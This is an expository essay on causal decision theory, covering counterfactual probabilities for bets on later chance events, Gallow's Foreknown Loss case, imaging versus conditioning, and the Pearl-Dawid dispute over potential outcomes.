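# Counterfactual probabilities in decision theory when an act comes before the events it is bet on

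## The problem: what would probably happen if you acted

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. The standard advice is to choose an act with the greatest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. But an agent who is still deciding may never perform the act, so she needs to know how probable each outcome would be if she did. Causal decision theory, a family of theories that philosophers began to develop in the 1970s, uses this counterfactual probability. These theories give the same advice about nearly all everyday choices. They differ over acts whose payoffs depend on later chance events, especially when the agent already has information about how those events will turn out.

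### One coin, tossed late or early

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a bet he calls Foreknown Loss. Someone will toss a fair coin whatever you do. You may buy a bet on heads that costs $50 and pays $150, so you end up $100 better off if the coin lands heads and $50 worse off if it lands tails. If you decline, you neither gain nor lose. Before you choose, an oracle brings news from the future that the coin will land tails. The oracle could be a time traveller, a fortune teller or an angel, as long as her reports are generally accurate and are caused by the events they describe.

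He reserves the word "foreknowledge" for knowledge of this kind. You may know that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but next winter's snow did not cause your belief. Perhaps nobody could ever have foreknowledge in this sense. Gallow replies that a rational person might still take seriously the possibility of having it. David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, went further. In a 1982 letter, printed with Rabinowicz's answer in *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009), he granted that suitable evidence could even convince a perfectly rational agent that she had news from the future. He found it "completely unclear" what such an agent ought to do.

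Gallow also assumes that how tomorrow's coin lands is as fixed a fact as how yesterday's coin landed. The toss is "still open" at the moment of choice only in the sense that heads and tails both have some chance of happening. There is still a fact about which will happen, and the oracle knows it.

In a variant called Early Toss, the coin and the payoffs are the same, but the coin was tossed a minute before you heard of the bet and now lies under a cup. A witness whom you trust exactly as much as you trusted the oracle has lifted the cup and tells you that the coin shows tails. This is an ordinary situation, since people often learn about past events from witnesses.

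In both cases you are virtually certain of tails, you stand to win or lose the same sums, and your bet has no influence on the coin. Apart from the odd way the oracle gets her news, the cases differ only in whether the toss or the choice comes first. Anyone who treats them differently has to explain why it should matter to what is rational whether the toss comes a minute before the choice or a minute after, while anyone who treats them alike has to decide what to make of the fact that in Foreknown Loss the coin has an even chance of landing heads when you choose.

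### Credence and chance

That last remark depends on a distinction between two kinds of probability. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that belongs to an agent. Philosophers usually spread credences over possible worlds, a world being one complete way things might be, and for a bet on a coin four worlds are enough:

- HB, where the coin lands heads and you bet;
- HN, where it lands heads and you do not bet;
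- TB, where it lands tails and you bet;
- TN, where it lands tails and you do not bet.

Your credences in the four possibilities add up to 1, and your credence in heads is the sum of your credences in HB and HN. Chance, by contrast, is a property of the coin and the circumstances of the toss, and doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

Lewis connected chance to credence, or degree of belief, with a short questionnaire in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Suppose you are sure that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else relevant. Your credence that it will land heads should be 50%. Next, suppose the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that its chance this time is 50%. Your credence should still be 50%, because past tosses are relevant to this one only as evidence of its chance, which you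 are already sure of. Now suppose it is afternoon and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. Your credence should rise close to 100%, even though you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

From answers like these Lewis drew a rule that he called the Principal Principle. Let H be the proposition that the coin lands heads, X the proposition that its chance of landing heads at time t is x, and E any further evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at t. Then for any reasonable initial credence function C, meaning the opinions of a reasonable agent who has yet to learn anything,

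C(H | X and E) = x.

Evidence is admissible, roughly, when it bears on the outcome only through the outcome's chance. The record of 86 heads is admissible, but evidence from the afternoon witness is not. The stock example of inadmissible evidence is a crystal ball. According to *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, if a reliable one shows you the coin coming up heads, your credence in heads should be near 1, whatever you think of the coin. The oracle's tip is also inadmissible. Without the exception for inadmissible evidence, the Principle would require you to ignore her.

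Someone unsure of an event's chance should set her credence in the event to the average of the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. In Lewis's example, an agent has credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35% and 0.51 that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8, or 0.62.

Chances also change with time. In another of Lewis's examples, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and toss a coin at each fork. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% when you start, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, and climb to 78% by 11:45. At 11:49 you get there, and from then on the chance is 100%. Likewise, a fair coin's chance of landing heads is 1/2 before the toss and either 1 or 0 after it.

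The twin bets differ in the chance of heads at the moment you choose. Before the tip, your credence in heads is 1/2 in both cases. In Foreknown Loss this is because you are sure that the chance is 1/2. In Early Toss the chance is already 1 or 0, and you give each possibility half your credence because you do not know which is true. The tip lowers your credence in heads to about 0 in both cases, but the chance when you choose is 1/2 in Foreknown Loss and 0 in Early Toss. Schwarz, in *Can evidence be inadmissible?*, notes that Lewis tied admissibility to history. By the time you choose, the coin the witness saw land is part of history, so her report is admissible relative to that moment, but the oracle's is not.

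Some philosophers would dispute this description. Gallow cites Hall, Meacham and Spencer for the view that, if you take yourself to know what the oracle told you, you should think the chance of tails is already greater than 1/2. The twins would then be more alike than they look. Gallow holds that the chance stays at 1/2 and only your credence changes. Lewis's afternoon witness seems to support him, because her testimony changes what you believe about the noon toss without changing what the chance was just before noon. It is hard to see why testimony before a toss should affect the chance if testimony after it does not, although someone who doubts that chance events can be foreknown need not accept the comparison.

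### Moving probability by hand

One way to get from your credences to the probability that you would win if you bet is to condition on betting. You drop the worlds in which you do not bet and scale up the others in proportion until they add up to 1. In Early Toss, before the witness speaks, suppose that your act credence (your credence that you will bet) is 0.4 and is independent of the coin. HB and TB then have 0.2 each, and HN and TN have 0.3 each. Conditioning on the bet removes HN and TN and divides the credences in HB and TB by 0.4, giving 0.5 each.

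The other method is imaging. *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, by Judea Pearl, contrasts it with conditioning. Conditioning spreads the probability of all the excluded worlds over all the surviving worlds, in proportion to the probabilities the survivors already had. Imaging moves each excluded world's probability separately, to the surviving worlds that most resemble it. The method grew out of Robert Stalnaker's suggestion, in a letter to Lewis, that decision theory should use the probability of a conditional ("if I did this, that would happen") in place of a conditional probability, and Lewis supplied the procedure. In our example, the world most like HN in which you bet seems to be HB, where the coin lies under the cup just as it does in HN. So HN's 0.3 goes to HB and TN's 0.3 goes to TB, which again makes the probabilities 0.5 each.

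The methods agree here because nothing connects your inclination to bet with the way the coin fell. Now suppose that the bookmaker has peeked under the cup and is bad at hiding what she saw. When the coin shows tails she is a little friendlier, and her friendliness makes people more likely to bet, usually without their noticing it. You know this. Your credences might now be 0.1 for HB, 0.4 for HN, 0.3 for TB and 0.2 for TN. Your credence in heads is still 0.5 and your act credence is still 0.4, but you are now more likely to bet if the coin shows tails.

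Conditioning on the bet means dividing the probabilities of HB (0.1) and TB (0.3) by their sum, 0.4. Heads then has probability 0.25 and tails 0.75, so the bet looks unfavorable. If we instead move HN's 0.4 to HB and TN's 0.2 to TB, heads and tails each have probability 0.5, and the bet looks favorable.

| Rule | HB after the move | TB after the move | Expected gain from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
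| Condition on betting | 0.25 | 0.75 | −$12.50 |
| Image, with the coin as it fell | 0.5 | 0.5 | +$25 |
| Image, with HN and TN each split evenly between HB and TB | 0.4 | 0.6 | +$10 |

Conditioning on your betting takes into account what the bet would indicate about the coin, given what you know of the bookmaker. Imaging, following the pattern of the second row, gives the probability that the coin would be heads up if you bet. Your credence in heads doesn't change under imaging, because betting doesn't turn the coin over.

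The last row of the table is a warning that imaging is a family of rules, since "most resemble" can mean various things. In Rabinowicz's general definition, an imaging function takes a world and an act and returns a probability distribution over worlds. The only condition is that all the probability goes to worlds where the agent performs the act. In Gallow's notation, would_A(v)(w) is the share of world v's probability that goes to world w when we suppose act A. Under this definition, all of HN's probability can go to HB, or half can go to HB and half to TB. Some of HB's probability can even go to TB, although you already bet in HB. Pearl's version does not allow this, since he counts every world as closest to itself. The requirement that a world where you perform the act keeps all its probability is called strong centring, and whether to accept it is one of the main points in dispute.

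### Why causal theorists do not simply condition

According to evidential decision theory, an agent should evaluate each act by conditioning on it. She should weight the value of each world where she performs the act by her credence in that world given the act, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. Gallow calls this total the act's news value, because it measures how glad she should be to learn that she has performed the act. The view is simple and needs no counterfactuals. Causal theorists reject it because of cases like the bookmaker's. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses between boxes that a predictor has filled in advance. Gallow gives a simpler, related case called No Difference.

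You may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Yesterday, someone predicted your choice and put $100 in each box if the prediction was Lefty, or $10 in each if it was Righty. You are certain that the prediction is correct, so you give credence to only two of the four combinations of contents and choice: each box contains $100 and you take Lefty, or each contains $10 and you take Righty. Your expected payoff is $100 conditional on taking Lefty and $10 conditional on taking Righty. An evidential theorist therefore tells you to take Lefty, and should think it worth paying up to $90 to be allowed to do so.

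A causal theorist asks what each box would get you. Either box would get you $100 if they each hold $100, and $10 if they each hold $10. So whichever choice you suppose, imaging moves the probability of the $100 world to a world with $100 in each box, and likewise for the $10 world. Both acts therefore have the same expected value, which is $100 times your credence that you will take Lefty plus $10 times your credence that you will take Righty. If your credence in taking Lefty is 0.4, that is $46 for either box, and you have no reason to prefer one to the other.

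Gallow admits that the pull towards Lefty is strong. An evidential theorist can point out that everyone who takes Lefty in this set-up leaves with $100 and everyone who takes Righty leaves with $10. In reply, Gallow asks us to imagine watching a friend choose when we can see into the boxes. We see $100 in each, and our friend pays $90 to take Lefty. That money is wasted, as it would be if we had seen $10 in each. He thinks the chooser confuses control over what she has reason to believe about the boxes with control over what is in them.

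The observer would advise the friend not to pay whatever she saw, and the friend can work out beforehand that any better informed adviser would say the same. This weakens the objection that the observer knows more than the friend does and that people have to act on the evidence they have. A committed evidential theorist can still say that advisers with the extra information are answering a different question. But the argument explains why causal theorists look for something other than conditioning, and Pearl adds some everyday reasons of the same sort. If people conditioned on their acts, patients would stay away from the doctor to make it less probable that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to ward off storms.

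### The common formula

No Difference contains no chance event later than the choice. Once there is one, causal theorists have to say how the probability moves, and here they disagree among themselves. Their theories nevertheless share a form. Rabinowicz writes it down as a general schema, which in the notation above is

U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w would_A(v)(w) V(w).

V(w) is the value of world w to the agent, in dollars for the bets. For each world v, the inner sum averages the values of the worlds A would lead to from v. The outer sum averages those results, weighted by the agent's credence in each v.

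If the bookmaker's coin stays as it fell, betting is worth $100 at HB and HN and −$50 at TB and TN. Weighted by 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, these make 10 + 40 − 15 − 10, or $25. With the rule in the last row of the table, betting is still worth $100 at HB and −$50 at TB, but it is worth $25 at HN and at TN, since each of them leads to an even bet. The sum is then 10 + 10 − 15 + 5, or $10. Both totals match the table, because moving all the probability first and then averaging the values gives the same result as working out what the act is worth at each world and then averaging by credence. Gallow prefers the second method because it shows the causal idea more clearly. An act is worth as much as the things it would bring about, and the agent takes an expectation because she doesn't know which world is hers.

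A theory that uses this schema is causal only if it interprets would_A(v)(w) as a measure of the tendency of A, at v, to bring w about. Suppose we instead let would_A(v)(w) be C(w | A), the agent's credence in w given the act, for every world v. This still meets the definition of an imaging function, but the formula then returns the evidential theorist's news value.

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow sorts the founders of the theory by how much they took to be determinate about what would happen if you acted. Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper assumed that for every available act there is a definite outcome it would have, so each world's whole probability goes to a single outcome. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only that each act would give its outcomes definite chances. Howard Sobel and James Joyce assumed even less and took the imaging function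 as their starting point.

Lewis did not write his theory in terms of imaging, but Rabinowicz shows how it fits. Lewis works with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does, and exactly one is true at each world. To evaluate A, Lewis takes the expected value of A together with K for each K, and weights it by the agent's credence in K:

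U(A) = Σ_K C(K) V(AK), where V(AK) = Σ_w C(w | AK) V(w).

The credence of each K is the sum of the credences of the worlds where it is true. So the sum over hypotheses can become a sum over worlds, with K_v standing for the hypothesis that is true at v:

U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w C(w | A K_v) V(w).

This is the schema again, with C(w | A K_v) in place of would_A(v)(w). (It requires you to give positive credence to A together with every K you take seriously, since otherwise the conditional credence is undefined.) Lewis's sum equals the one that Sobel and Joyce use if you have no inadmissible evidence and would_A gives the chances that would obtain if you performed A. The first condition fails in Foreknown Loss, because the tip is inadmissible evidence.

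### Three questions of order

Talk of an act that "comes before" the event it is a bet on runs together several matters that are better kept apart.

The answer depends partly on the time at which we evaluate the chance. In Foreknown Loss the chance of heads is 1/2 when you choose and 0 after the toss. In Early Toss it was 1/2 two minutes ago and is 0 now. A common suggestion is to use the chance shortly before the act we are supposing. The blog post *Supposing the truth* argues against always using the chance at that time. Suppose you watch someone toss a fair coin, and it lands heads. How confident should you be that it lands heads, on the supposition that he tosses it? Just before the toss the chance was 1/2. But you already know that he tossed it and that it landed heads, so the supposition gives you no reason to change your beliefs, and your confidence should be 1. The argument assumes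 that supposing something you already fully believe leaves your credences unchanged. That is plausible, though it comes close to assuming strong centring from the start.

Whether an event comes after your act is a separate question from whether it causally depends on your act. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, describes a game in which you win $2 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails, and a time traveller tells you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. The toss comes after your decision, as in Foreknown Loss, but it happens only if you play. If you decline, there is no toss for the time traveller to have seen, and he has told you nothing about how it would have gone. In Foreknown Loss someone tosses the coin even if you decline, and the oracle has reported the result. Sidney Morgenbesser's remark about a refused bet on a coin that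 then lands heads also concerns a toss that doesn't depend on the bet. Lewis's own puzzle, about whether to buy armour for a battle you know you will survive, resembles Schwarz's game because what you foreknow may depend on what you do.

An agent can take in her evidence and then suppose that she performs the act, or she can do these in the opposite order. As Gallow presents the orthodox causal view, she conditions her initial credences on all her evidence, including the tip, and then images the result on the act. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, bases his theory on the interventions that causal models represent. Gallow reconstructs it as the reverse procedure, in which the agent images her initial credences on the act and then conditions on the evidence. As long as the imaging rule leaves unchanged everything that the act does not influence, the two procedures give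 the same answer unless the evidence concerns something causally downstream of the act.

With other imaging rules, the results of the two orders can differ more. For example, a rule might split each world's probability evenly between heads and tails. If the agent learns the tip first, she rules out HB and HN, but supposing the bet then gives some probability back to HB. If she supposes the bet first and then learns the tip, HB ends with zero probability.

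## The view that every act already has a definite outcome

The earliest causal decision theory used the simplest kind of imaging function, which moves all of a world's probability to a single world where the agent performs the act. Stalnaker proposed the idea, and *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gave the theory its classic statement. On this view, even if you decline a bet, there is one world that would have been actual if you had taken it, and that world determines whether you would have won.

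Write A □→ O for the counterfactual "if A were done, O would result". The theory tells you to choose the act with the greatest value of

U(A) = Σ_O C(A □→ O) V(O).

For each possible outcome, you multiply its value by your credence that the act would result in it, then add up the products. Your credence in A □→ O, the claim that act A would result in outcome O, is your total credence in the worlds where A would lead to O. With the bookmaker's coin, your credence is 0.5 that betting would win and 0.5 that it would lose, so the bet is again worth $25.

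Since every world settles an outcome for each act, we can also sort worlds by their whole list of outcomes. Two lists matter for the bookmaker's bet. On both, you gain nothing if you decline, but if you bet, you gain $100 on one and lose $50 on the other. Gallow shows that such lists can serve as Lewis's dependency hypotheses, and that Lewis's formula then gives the same values as the formula that uses credences in counterfactuals. Your credence in A □→ O is the sum of your credences in the lists that pair A with O, and the value of doing A when a list is true is the value of the outcome it pairs with A, so the two formulas add up the same products in a different order. The proof assumes that an outcome settles everything you care about, and that each outcome consists of an act and a state of the world.

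### When no outcome is definite

The theory depends on what Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy, the principle that for every available act A and every world, there is an outcome O such that A □→ O is true at that world. This principle is easy to confuse with conditional excluded middle, the principle that "A □→ O or A □→ not-O" is always true.

Suppose nobody will toss a certain coin unless you bet on it, and you decline. Conditional excluded middle says that either you would have won if you had bet, or you would have lost if you had bet. In classical logic an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is, so one of those two counterfactuals must be true, and conditional excluded middle is equivalent to counterfactual determinacy. But philosophers who use a supervaluationist semantics might say that several worlds are equally good candidates for the one that would have been actual,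 and that a sentence is true only if it is true in every candidate. You either win or lose in each candidate, so the "or" sentence is true in all of them. But you win in some and lose in others, so neither half is true. A supervaluationist can therefore accept conditional excluded middle and still deny counterfactual determinacy.

Gallow uses a bad bet to show that the formula needs the stronger principle. Someone about to flip a coin offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose it is indeterminate which, so that "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false at every world. Your credence in each is then zero, and the bet is worth 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0. Declining is also worth $0, so the theory permits you to take a bet on which you are certain to lose at least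 $99. By the same arithmetic, a bet that costs $1 and pays $100 on heads is also worth $0.

The weights should add up to 1, but here they add up to 0. One could respond by insisting that there is a definite outcome that taking the bet would have. Lewis instead included chances in the counterfactuals, so that if you took the bet, there would be a 1/2 chance of losing $99 and a 1/2 chance of losing $100. This gives the bet its correct value of −$99.50.

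### Counterfactual or causal?

In a 2023 article, Brian Hedden defends the Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper formula under the name "counterfactual decision theory". He argues that it differs from causal decision theory "properly so-called" and improves on it. Gallow replies that it is a version of causal decision theory, and by far the most popular one.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the first one aside and break the window instead, and you will have wasted some effort. Hedden grants that every existing version of causal decision theory implies that you should not throw. But your throw would cause the window to break, so he thinks this verdict departs from the theory's guiding idea, which is to judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

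Gallow answers by distinguishing two causal relations. Your throw would be the cause of the breakage, which matters for deciding who should pay for the glass. But whether you throw makes no difference to whether the window breaks, so you have no control over the breakage. He argues that the theory's founders, despite some loose wording, were mostly concerned with influence and control, and that the theory takes its name from these.

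In another case, you can walk before dinner or stay home. You care about whether you walk and whether dessert is cake or jello, and dessert is already made. Hedden suggests that causal decision theory leaves out the value of walking, because a walk does not cause itself. Gallow calculates the value of each act using Lewis's formula. Suppose walking and cake together are worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, neither is worth 0, and your credence in cake is 1/2. The formula gives 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3 for walking and 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1 for staying home. It includes the value of the walk because it evaluates the act together with each dependency hypothesis. Hedden's remaining objection depends on deterministic laws of nature.

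Gallow's replies to these two cases succeed, though the window does show that "choose what will cause the best results" is a poor slogan for the theory. There is also a reason to keep the word "causal". In Newcomb's problem you can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with another box that contains $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Suppose you took both boxes and left with $1,000. Many people can hear each of the following as true:

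- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had taken one box, the prediction would still have been that you would take two, and you would have got nothing.

Both sentences give the act a definite outcome, so both are consistent with counterfactual determinacy. A causal theorist needs the second, which holds fixed everything your choice does not influence. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, also treat a counterfactual model of deliberation as characteristic of causal decision theory.

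The remaining real disagreement is about what to do if determinacy is false. Lewis and Skyrms would instead use the chances that each act would give its outcomes. Hedden thinks that anyone who doubts that there are definite outcomes should also doubt that there are always definite chances. In that case he would start from an imaging function, as Sobel and Joyce do. Joyce gives the example of a child you never have, and thinks there is no answer to what her chance of becoming a dentist would have been.

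### Inferring the background or drawing it again

Structural causal models, which statisticians and computer scientists use to predict the effects of interventions, also assume that every act already has a definite outcome. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and other variables, each with an equation that computes its value from those of other variables. The model is acyclic if no chain of equations leads from a variable back to itself. In an acyclic model, the values of the background variables determine all the others, so all the uncertainty is about the background. Huber points out in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that once the background values are fixed, no uncertainty is left about what is the case, or about what would be the case if someone set one of the other variables by hand.

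*Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a three-step procedure for answering "what if" questions. You first infer from your evidence what the background is likely to be. You then set the act, removing its dependence on whatever normally determines it. Finally, you recompute its consequences using the probabilities from the first step.

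The textbook takes an example from Pearl in which a captain may order two shooters to fire at a prisoner, who dies if either of them does. Suppose the captain gives the order with probability 1/2, and each shooter independently does as he was told with probability 0.9. You learn that the second shooter fired. Would the prisoner have died if that shooter had not fired?

Your evidence raises the probability of an order from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the first shooter fired is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If you then suppose that the second shooter holds his fire, and leave the captain and the first shooter as they were, the prisoner still dies with probability 0.82. If you had supposed this before learning anything, the order and the prisoner's death would each have had probability 0.5.

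Inferring the background therefore gives a different result from drawing a new one. In the three-step procedure, the actual and counterfactual scenarios share every chance input, including the first shooter's disposition to obey. Each scenario has its own copy of only the act and its effects.

The two methods give opposite advice in Foreknown Loss when the coin is treated as a background variable. You know from the oracle's tip that the coin's value is tails. If you keep that value, set the act to betting, and recompute the payoff, you get a loss of $50. If you instead draw the coin afresh after setting the act, heads and tails each have probability 1/2 and the bet is worth $25.

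In these models, a variable belongs to the background if nothing else in the model influences it, regardless of when its value is settled. The coin is therefore part of the background even though someone tosses it after you choose. If the toss happened only when you bet, a deterministic model would need a background variable for how the coin would land if tossed, and that variable would have a value even in worlds where nobody ever tosses the coin. This is a considerable commitment, and one can reject it while agreeing with Gallow that there is already a fact about how tomorrow's coin will land.

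### Acting as imaging

Pearl and Huber have both shown that supposing an intervention in a causal model amounts to imaging, though they rely on different assumptions.

Pearl describes each world by the act X, the variables Y that the act may affect, and all other variables Z, which he treats as the past. Worlds with the same past count as equally similar to any given world. When several worlds are equally similar, they share the probability moved to them in proportion to the probability they already had.

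Suppose that half of all patients have a severe form of a disease. Doctors treat some of these, who make up 0.2 of all patients, and leave the other 0.3 untreated. Half of the severe cases who get the treatment recover, so "severe, treated, recovers" and "severe, treated, does not recover" have probability 0.1 each. When we suppose that doctors treat everyone, the untreated severe cases have to give up their 0.3. It goes to the two treated worlds with the same past, in equal parts because their probabilities are equal, and each ends with 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. In general, a world where the agent does x, with past z and result y, ends up with

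P(y | x, z) P(z),

which is also the standard formula for an intervention that sets X to x.

In this example, each untreated world's probability goes to two worlds, so Pearl's result does not require every act to have a definite outcome. He also notes that the total would be the same if the probabilities of all the excluded worlds with a given past were first combined and then distributed. We cannot tell from the effects of the intervention which worlds received the probability of each excluded world.

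Each of Huber's worlds specifies the value of every background variable. He assumes that the model is acyclic, that its equations are deterministic, and that an intervention doesn't change the probabilities of the background variables. Before the intervention, the equations have one solution for each setting of the background variables, and the world that solves them has all of that setting's probability. The intervention replaces the equation for the act with a fixed value, and the new equations also have one solution for each setting. Each world's probability therefore moves to a single world with the same background values, as in Stalnaker's theory.

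He then shows that we could have reached the same result by conditioning. He starts with a probability function that gives some probability to every combination of values, including those that break the equations. Conditioning that function on the new set of solutions yields the probabilities after the intervention. The proposition we condition on is that an intervention made the agent perform the act while the rest of the model held, which is stronger than the proposition that the agent performs the act. With the bookmaker's coin, conditioning on your betting lowered the probability of heads to 0.25. If you condition instead on the proposition that an intervention made you bet, the bookmaker's friendliness no longer explains the bet, so the probability of heads stays at 0.5.

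Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory that takes account of the agent's total evidence, which often includes the fact that she brings about the act by herself. The mathematics is sound, but it supports the evidential theorist less than it seems to. In No Difference, someone who tells you to take Lefty is conditioning on the choice alone, because she thinks that your choice still has its usual connection with the prediction. The original dispute between causal and evidential theorists is about whether a deliberating agent should regard her choice as an intervention that breaks such connections.

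### Whom the treatment would save

If every act has a definite outcome, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2000), a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid, sets out the four possible types of response. A patient may recover either way, only if treated, only if untreated, or in neither case. Here, "saved" refers to the second type and "harmed" to the third.

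Suppose we have learned from a large randomised trial that patients recover with probability 1/2 whether or not doctors treat them. Let s be the share of patients whom treatment would save, meaning that they would recover only if treated. Half of all patients would recover if treated, so the share who would recover either way is 1/2 − s. Half would also recover if untreated, so the share whom treatment would harm, who would recover only if untreated, must be s. The remaining 1/2 − s would not recover in either case. No share can be negative, so s can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The trial cannot narrow this range because we see only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

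| How the two outcomes pair | Recover either way | Saved | Harmed | Never recover | Chance that treatment would have saved an untreated patient who did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

An untreated patient who did not recover is either someone the treatment would have saved or someone who would not have recovered either way. Together these two types make up half of all patients, so the chance in the last column is s divided by 1/2, or 2s. The same trial results are compatible with telling the patient's family that treatment would have made no difference and with telling them that it would certainly have saved him.

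Foreknown Loss has the same form, with betting in place of treatment and heads in place of recovery. You know that the coin will land tails, so you lose $50 in the worlds where you bet. In the worlds where you decline, the coin would have landed heads with probability 2s if you had bet. Suppose your act credence is 0.4 and your inclination to bet is no evidence about the coin. Then the bet is worth −$50 if the outcomes of betting and declining are always the same, 0.4 × (−$50) + 0.6 × $25 = −$5 if they are independent, and 0.4 × (−$50) + 0.6 × $100 = $40 if they are always opposite. Determinacy alone therefore does not settle whether you should bet.

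Your bet has no influence on the coin, which seems to favour the first row. But inferring the first row from causal independence requires a further principle, and someone can accept that each act has a definite outcome without accepting that principle. Experimenters have tested whether people judge such coins in line with the first row.

### Dawid's charge of fatalism

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, objects that we can never observe both potential outcomes or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also calls the approach fatalistic, because it assumes that a patient's response to each treatment already exists before he is treated and that the doctor's choice only reveals it.

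Pearl concedes that the picture looks "horridly fatalistic" if the background variable merely identifies the patient, as though this person were doomed to react in a certain way. He recommends reading the variable more broadly, as the sum of everything that might affect the reaction, including factors that operate after the treatment. On that reading, the patient himself has no fixed response, and the model implies only that the treatment and all those factors together determine the outcome. Pearl compares this with Laplace's view that nature's laws are deterministic and that randomness reflects our ignorance. Dawid's followers may reply that the outcome is still fated, but by the patient's surroundings rather than by something in the patient.

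The word "fatalism" is misleading, because a fatalist usually thinks that the outcome will be the same whatever you do, whereas the outcome for a patient of the saved type depends entirely on what the doctor does. The remaining objection is that the theory requires facts about untaken acts that no experiment could reveal, and that these facts must exist even where chance is irreducible. Pearl himself accepts that quantum phenomena may conflict with the Laplacean picture.

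Pearl gives two further answers to the question of whether we can test claims about potential outcomes. First, some of the assumptions have testable consequences. One is monotonicity, which here means that the treatment harms nobody, and which a comparison of experimental with non-experimental data can refute. If it holds in the example above, the shares of people harmed and people saved are both 0. Second, Pearl considers someone who took an aspirin, lost her headache, and asks whether it would have stayed if she had not taken it. He reads this as a prediction about her next headache, which we can test by following people through several episodes, provided that their characteristics do not change.

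The aspirin test works to the extent that the relevant background persists from one headache to the next. A person's metabolism may well persist, but whatever makes a fair coin land tails on one toss does not carry over to the next. Further tosses are therefore evidence about the chance of heads, but not about how the first toss would have gone if you had acted otherwise. So Pearl's reply is much better for medicine than for Foreknown Loss.

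Pearl also defends potential outcomes as tools. He compares them to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to prove results about real ones, and adds that a statistician who distrusts deterministic models can regard them as limiting cases of ordinary probabilistic models that fit the same data. This justifies using potential outcomes in calculations whose results we can check by other means, but it gives no reason to believe one row of the table rather than another.

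The argument has since moved to the choice of treatment for individual patients. Pearl and others have proposed that doctors use information about potential outcomes when making this choice. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that nobody should use it in practice. Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, continues to defend his own decision-theoretic approach in an exchange with Thomas Richardson and James Robins.

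For a doctor who cares only about whether the patient recovers, the pairing of the outcomes makes no difference. She compares two recovery rates, and both are 1/2 in every row of the table, whatever the value of s. But s matters if she cares about something besides recovery, for instance if she thinks it worse to harm a patient than to fail to save one. It also matters if she has news of how things will turn out, as the bettor does in Foreknown Loss. Without such news, an agent who cares only about the payoff needs to know how probable each outcome would be under each act, but not how the outcomes of different acts are paired.

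## The view that uses the chances at the moment of choice

It is hard to say whether you would have won a bet on a coin that nobody tossed, but much easier to say what your chance of winning would have been. Causal theorists who doubt that every act has a definite outcome therefore work with these chances. They spread each world's probability over worlds where you perform the act, and each of those worlds gets a share equal to its chance given the act:

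would_A(v)(w) = Ch_v(w | A).

Ch_v is the chance function of world v at the moment of choice. Ch_v(w | A) is therefore the ordinary, uncentred chance of w given A, and later events do not change it. If the coin is fair, then even when you bet and win in a world, half of that world's probability moves to a world where you bet and lose, so strong centring fails on this view.

### How the founders arrived at chances

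Skyrms wanted to rely as little as possible on unexplained counterfactuals, which he found ambiguous. As Gallow describes it, Skyrms's theory starts from the factors that are causally relevant to the outcome but outside our influence when we decide. A complete hypothesis about these factors, together with an act, determines a chance for each outcome. Like Lewis, Skyrms then averages the act's value over these hypotheses.

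Lewis kept the counterfactuals but made them about what the chances would be if the agent performed a given act. He called a set with one such counterfactual for each available act a probabilistic full pattern. His main thesis was that agents should calculate expected utility from dependency hypotheses. His subsidiary thesis was that each dependency hypothesis is the conjunction of the counterfactuals in such a pattern. He had misgivings about the subsidiary thesis, and Gallow suspects he worried that even the chances might sometimes be unsettled.

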